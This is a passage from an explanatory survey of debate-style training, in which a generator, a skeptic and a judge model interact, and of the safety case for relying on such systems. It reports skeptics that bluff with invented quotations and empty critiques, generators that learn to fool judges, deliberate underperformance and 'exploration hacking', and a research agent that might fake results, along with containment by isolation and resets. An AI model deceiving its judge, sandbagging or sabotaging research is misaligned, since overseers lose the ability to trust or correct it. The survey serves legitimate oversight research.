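They summarised the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every ruling is correct and 0 when the rulings are unrelated to the truth. In the symbols used here, it equals

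(f − t) × √(A(1 − A) / (W(1 − W))).

The coefficient depends on the gap between the two refutation rates and on how many answers are correct. It falls from 0.62 to 0.58 between the first two rows of the table, although the adjudicator is equally reliable in both. Researchers should therefore report both error rates alongside the coefficient.

### The Propose-Critique-Decide runs

The first training experiments measured the judge's accuracy rather than the generator's. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a 4-point gain in judge accuracy on reading questions after debate training, and no such gain in consultancy. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, which were wrong half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether training leads a model to propose better answers.

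In 2026, another team let the generator choose its own answer in a game called Propose-Critique-Decide. Both players ran on Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The team trained against two judges, the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B and the same Qwen3 model that the players used, and compared four kinds of training:

- a lone generator that earns the judge's approval
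- a generator and a skeptic, with one solution and one critique
- the same game with a rebuttal by the generator and a final reply by the skeptic
- a lone generator that earns a reward for matching the known answer.

The team expected the lone generator with the judge to do worst and the one with known answers to do best. This happened with the Llama judge, and both games fell in between. Proposal accuracy on held-out questions rose in all four setups. With the Qwen3 judge, the four setups were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so a skeptic could add little.

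The judge's rulings got worse at the same time. In the longer game with the Llama judge, the share of rulings that matched the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The same happened with the Qwen3 judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the skeptic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, calling it incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof" without identifying an error. In the longer game, the skeptic often first agreed that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong on its final turn, when the generator could no longer answer.

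The team gave two causes. The skeptic always gains by persuading the judge that the answer is wrong, so it has no reason to be honest, and it also speaks last. They suggested penalizing the skeptic heavily if the generator can show that a critique is empty, and having both players submit their final statements at the same time. Simultaneous statements are a simple change that removes the skeptic's advantage of speaking last. The penalty may do little if the judge that believed the critique also decides whether it is empty.

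These results come from a single random seed, and the team did not claim that one method had beaten another. They had also spent more effort improving the prompts for the games than for the lone generator, and didn't test how much of the gain came from a line in the prompts about seeking the truth. A 100-step run cost only about $250, so repeating the comparison with several seeds would be affordable. Kenton and colleagues raise another problem. They think the players could already solve most of these questions, and that the team therefore had to handicap them by capping their reasoning at 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

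#### How answers can improve while the judge rejects more of them

A likely explanation is that the training compared each answer's reward with the average for the eight answers the generator wrote to that question. If a harsh skeptic makes all eight less likely to survive, the average falls too, and correct answers can still earn rewards above it.

Suppose five of the eight answers are correct:

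| | Correct answer survives | Wrong answer survives | Group average | Correct answer compared with average | Wrong answer compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early skeptic | 90% | 30% | 67.5% | +22.5 points | −37.5 points |
| Harsh skeptic | 40% | 5% | 26.9% | +13.1 points | −21.9 points |

Although the harsh skeptic gets 60% of correct answers refuted, training still pushes the generator towards correct answers, at about 58% of the original strength. If g is the share of correct answers in the group, a correct answer's average advantage is (1 − g)(f − t) and a wrong answer's is −g(f − t). The learning signal therefore depends on f − t, the gap between the refutation rates of wrong and correct answers, which also determines whether the payoffs favour truth.

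*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable reward checks, finds the same scaling. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also concludes that while the gap is positive, errors mostly change how fast a model learns, not what it ends up learning. Its experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors found the predicted boundary at a gap of zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) deliberately added random errors to the checker's decisions. When the checker accepted 5% of wrong programs, the peak test score was 0.892 if it rejected 5% of correct programs and 0.896 if it rejected half of them. When it rejected half of the correct programs and accepted half of the wrong ones, the peak was 0.781. These figures also come from one seed.

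Nobody has tested this explanation on the Propose-Critique-Decide runs. The errors in those experiments were also random, whereas a skeptic can aim its bluffs at the correct answers that are hardest to defend. Researchers could test the explanation by recording how often correct and wrong answers to the same question survive at each stage of training. If the explanation is right, correct answers should survive more often than wrong ones while accuracy rises, and learning should slow as that gap narrows.

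The explanation also predicts a limit. If the skeptic gets 98% of correct answers and 99% of wrong ones refuted, and each ruling is either a win or a loss, then about seven in eight groups contain no surviving answer. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so the generator learns nothing from it.

### Training with limits on the skeptic

Kenton and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in August 2026. The players used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The players started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

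| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees the skeptic's objection | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The skeptic recovered about 45% of the accuracy gap between using the judge alone and using known answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak with the skeptic, and the judge's rulings remained about as reliable as before. Without a skeptic, accuracy fell after the peak as the generator learned to fool the judge. A designer without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is more valuable than the extra two points suggest.

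Both results are tentative. They come from three runs without a skeptic, four with one, and one with known answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their reported 99.9% probability that the skeptic raised the peak is too high, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the game at a quarter of the lone generator's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower learning could explain part of the delay before any decline, so it would have been useful to train a lone generator at the lower rate for comparison.

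The game worked only when the skeptic's critiques were limited to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the skeptic wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. This fits the prediction that a skeptic's harshness is harmless only up to a point, since a generator that always loses has little to learn from. But a lack of signal should only make accuracy stall, so something else must also have gone wrong. One possibility, which Kenton and colleagues mention, is that two players who share one model interfere with each other's learning.

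The skeptic pointed out genuine gaps in the solutions, but even with the 150-word limit it quibbled over the wording of the problems, for example by asking whether a number had to be real. The limit also restricts honest critiques, because some errors take longer to explain.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The skeptic now bluffed far more often, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely accusing the generator of misreading the problem. A rebuttal from the generator, which had made no difference with the normal judge, now raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached without one. The rebuttals were as full of capitals and accusations as the critiques, but they gave the judge a reason to recheck the mathematics.

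In a separate test, they kept the generator fixed and trained the skeptic with known answers. The skeptic quickly learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but was much slower to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. Its knowledge was evidently not the main obstacle in this setting. Either the judge's rulings were too noisy to learn from or they were hard to change.

### Adding a skeptic and making it stronger

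Arcadia Alignment, a research group, asked in 2026 how much of the benefit comes from having a skeptic at all and how much from the skeptic's efforts to win. It generated many solutions and critiques and selected the ones that did best with the judge, a method called best-of-N, instead of training the players. The group first calculated how each solution would fare against a skeptic of a given strength, then which solution a generator of a given strength would pick.

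Suppose the generator has written three solutions and the skeptic two critiques of each. The judge gives these chances that the solution is correct:

| Solution | Without a critique | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Ordinary skeptic | Stronger skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (correct) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Y (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Z (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

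The ordinary skeptic picks a critique at random, so its column is an average. The stronger skeptic draws twice and keeps the more damaging critique, which gives the lower score three times in four. The generator draws three solutions, possibly with repeats, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is the top solution 19 times in 27, the middle one 7 times and the bottom one once.

Without a skeptic, the wrong solution Y scores highest. Selection raises the generator's average score from 0.77 to 0.86 but lowers its accuracy from chance (33%) to 26%. With the ordinary skeptic, the correct solution X scores highest and accuracy rises to 70%. The stronger skeptic lowers every score and reverses the ranking of Y and Z, but X still scores highest, so accuracy stays at 70%.

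The real study looked much like this example. It used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), miniF2F (proofs in the formal language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and Qwen3.6-35B was the judge. Each question had 50 solutions, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, at a cost of about $500. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that the generator solved between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

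When the generator optimised against the judge alone, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on the puzzles but fell on the programming problems. Adding a skeptic reversed that fall and improved accuracy on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Some of these gains could have come from the models writing more text, so the study gave a lone generator a matching amount of extra thinking time. The debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

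Neither making the skeptic select its most damaging critiques nor optimising the rebuttals produced a significant gain in any of the three domains. The pattern held for other players and judges, and for 30 questions that Arcadia Alignment picked at random from those the generator solved only some of the time.

The effect varied between questions. A stronger skeptic did help on five of the ten programming problems, which Arcadia Alignment attributes to the skeptic's success at computing an input on which the program fails. One program used a formula for the expected length of a random walk. A weak critique left the judge's estimate that the program was correct at 59%. A strong one brought it down to zero by testing a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a row and ends when it has visited both ends. The formula gives 6 steps, and the critique gave 4 as the correct answer. It is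 actually 5, because the walk takes one step to the first end and an average of four more to the other. The verdict was right because the formula is wrong, but the judge accepted a miscalculation as decisive proof, and a confident miscalculation might work just as well against a correct program.

#### Whether adversarial pressure does the work

The usual argument for the game is that a skeptic trying to win will expose flaws that a disinterested one would miss. Arcadia Alignment's result neither supports nor refutes this argument. The method can't detect small gains, because a strongly optimised skeptic relies on only a few of the 50 critiques, which makes the estimates noisy. The players also had no private reasoning, so the skeptic often listed several false flaws before it found the real one, and by then the judge may have stopped believing the skeptic.

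A follow-up analysis in the comments on the study compared two ways to use extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved the generator's choice considerably. Using the same critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on the programming problems when the generator could reply. A designer who can get ten critiques per answer might therefore do better to average the scores than to keep the harshest critique.

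Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a fixed skeptic did no better than no skeptic, and concluded that the skeptic has to train alongside the generator. Both results may be right. Best-of-N selects among answers the generator would already give and treats each question separately, whereas training can discover a trick that works against the same skeptic on every question. A fixed skeptic may be good enough until the generator learns what the skeptic overlooks, as seems to have happened with code in the RLAC experiments. A long training run against a fixed skeptic would show whether accuracy eventually drops, and a matching run in which the skeptic also trains would show whether the drop comes later.

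### Players of adjustable strength

In 2026, another team revisited the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits and added a lone generator for comparison. The team divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw only four of them. The generator named what the image showed, then revealed cells to support its answer. In the adversarial version, a skeptic chose two of the four cells and tried to lower the judge's confidence in that answer. The images came from three collections (digits, clothes, and photographs of animals and vehicles), each used in its original form and in a form altered to hide the simplest clues.

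The players were quantilisers, which choose at random from the best few options. Widening the choice to all options produces random play, and narrowing it to one produces perfect play, so the team could adjust each player's strength without training it.

When the judge had learned only from randomly chosen cells, a generator playing alone gave worse answers as it got stronger. Its proposal accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points between random and perfect play, depending on the image set. With a skeptic of equal strength, accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its level under random play. When both played perfectly, accuracy was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than with the generator alone.

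The skeptic mostly prevented damage, so this result supports opposition less strongly than it appears to. With random play, the generator's answer amounts to the judge's average output over all possible sets of four cells. At equal strengths, the adversarial game never beat this average by more than 2.9 points. The skeptic kept the generator away from unusual combinations of cells that happen to fool the judge, but it added little information of its own.

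The team then used the true labels to train the judge on the cells that the players chose, and the skeptic's advantage disappeared. When the judge could also see the generator's answer, proposal accuracy on the digits was about 94% with or without a skeptic in the best versions of the game. The trained judge mostly trusted the generator's answer but trusted it less when the cells showed it was false, which was enough to keep the generator truthful without a skeptic.

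Random evidence may be unusually informative about pictures, since four random patches of a digit usually suggest the right digit, while four random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it. The judges were also small image classifiers that couldn't read an argument. The result is therefore weak evidence about debates in language, but it suggests that experiments on those debates should include a comparison with a judge trained on a lone generator's output.

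### What has to hold besides good payoffs

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained this way. Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. The system in their example does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The argument has four parts:

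1. Training has brought the players close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. Close to equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below a fixed limit while the system is in use.
4. Errors below that limit can't cause unacceptable harm.

Good payoffs help only with the second part, and only if the judge is reliable. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make the full argument convincingly yet.

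#### Enough exploration

Training may never find a winning honest strategy even when one exists, as the failed attempts to train prover-estimator players suggest. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies players who have to learn from verdicts how the judge decides. It constructs cases in which opposed players never learn the right answers, although cooperating players could learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. In those cases, an opponent who only wants to win has no reason to make arguments whose verdicts would teach the generator anything.

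A capable model could also hold back deliberately. It might never try a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about, so training would never reinforce that argument. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They want evidence that the players aren't passing up large rewards, but they say nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this. One suggestion they make is to hold the generator fixed and keep training the skeptic. If the generator's reward hardly falls, they would take that as a sign that it had not been holding back. Matching players against earlier and later opponents, as Kenton and colleagues did, is a weaker check because it covers only strategies that training has already found.

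Kenton and colleagues tested whether rewards can overcome an instruction to do badly. They told the generator to give wrong answers, and after some training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems about as well as before. They describe this as a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is easier to train away than a habit. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained models to underperform and found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the removal of this behavior.

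#### Judge errors within bounds

The safety case assumes that human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach a judge. How reliable they must be depends on where the errors fall. Lechner and colleagues proved that a few badly placed errors can cause many more mistakes. In their worst cases, a learner who would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 20 and k = 10, that is on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a good method can keep the total near the number of wrong labels, plus terms that grow more slowly. Learning from debate is more fragile because the learner sees only a verdict on the arguments and never the true answer.

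A bound on the judge's errors also has to be established for the judge that will be used. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues with two capable models as judges, the same debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. The experiment involved no training, and players who had learned to exploit either judge would presumably have done more harm to its accuracy.

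#### Behaviour that carries over to use

Bad behaviour learned in training may carry over to new questions more easily than good behaviour. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from a judge transferred better to held-out problems than rewards for correct answers, especially when they cut the training set to a fifth of its size. They suspect that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few training questions on which the judge can be fooled could affect a generator's answers to many others.

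Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and puzzles, where researchers can check the answers. Elasky and colleagues warn that results from such tasks don't show that debate works for questions with less clear-cut answers.

Buhl and colleagues' plan to keep retraining the system during use works only if the maximum damage between updates is small compared with everything at stake. They calculate this maximum by multiplying the most damage one decision can do by the number of decisions between updates. If a bad decision costs at most $1,000 and developers retrain after every 500 decisions, up to $500,000 is at risk between updates.

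An average error rate also doesn't show whether the errors are connected. If 1% of answers are bad, a thousand answers contain about ten bad ones, and a dishonest system could make all ten serve the same purpose. In the safety case, the research agent therefore works in a data centre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it sends back a report and the developers reset the data centre, which makes it harder for harmful actions in one period to build on earlier ones.
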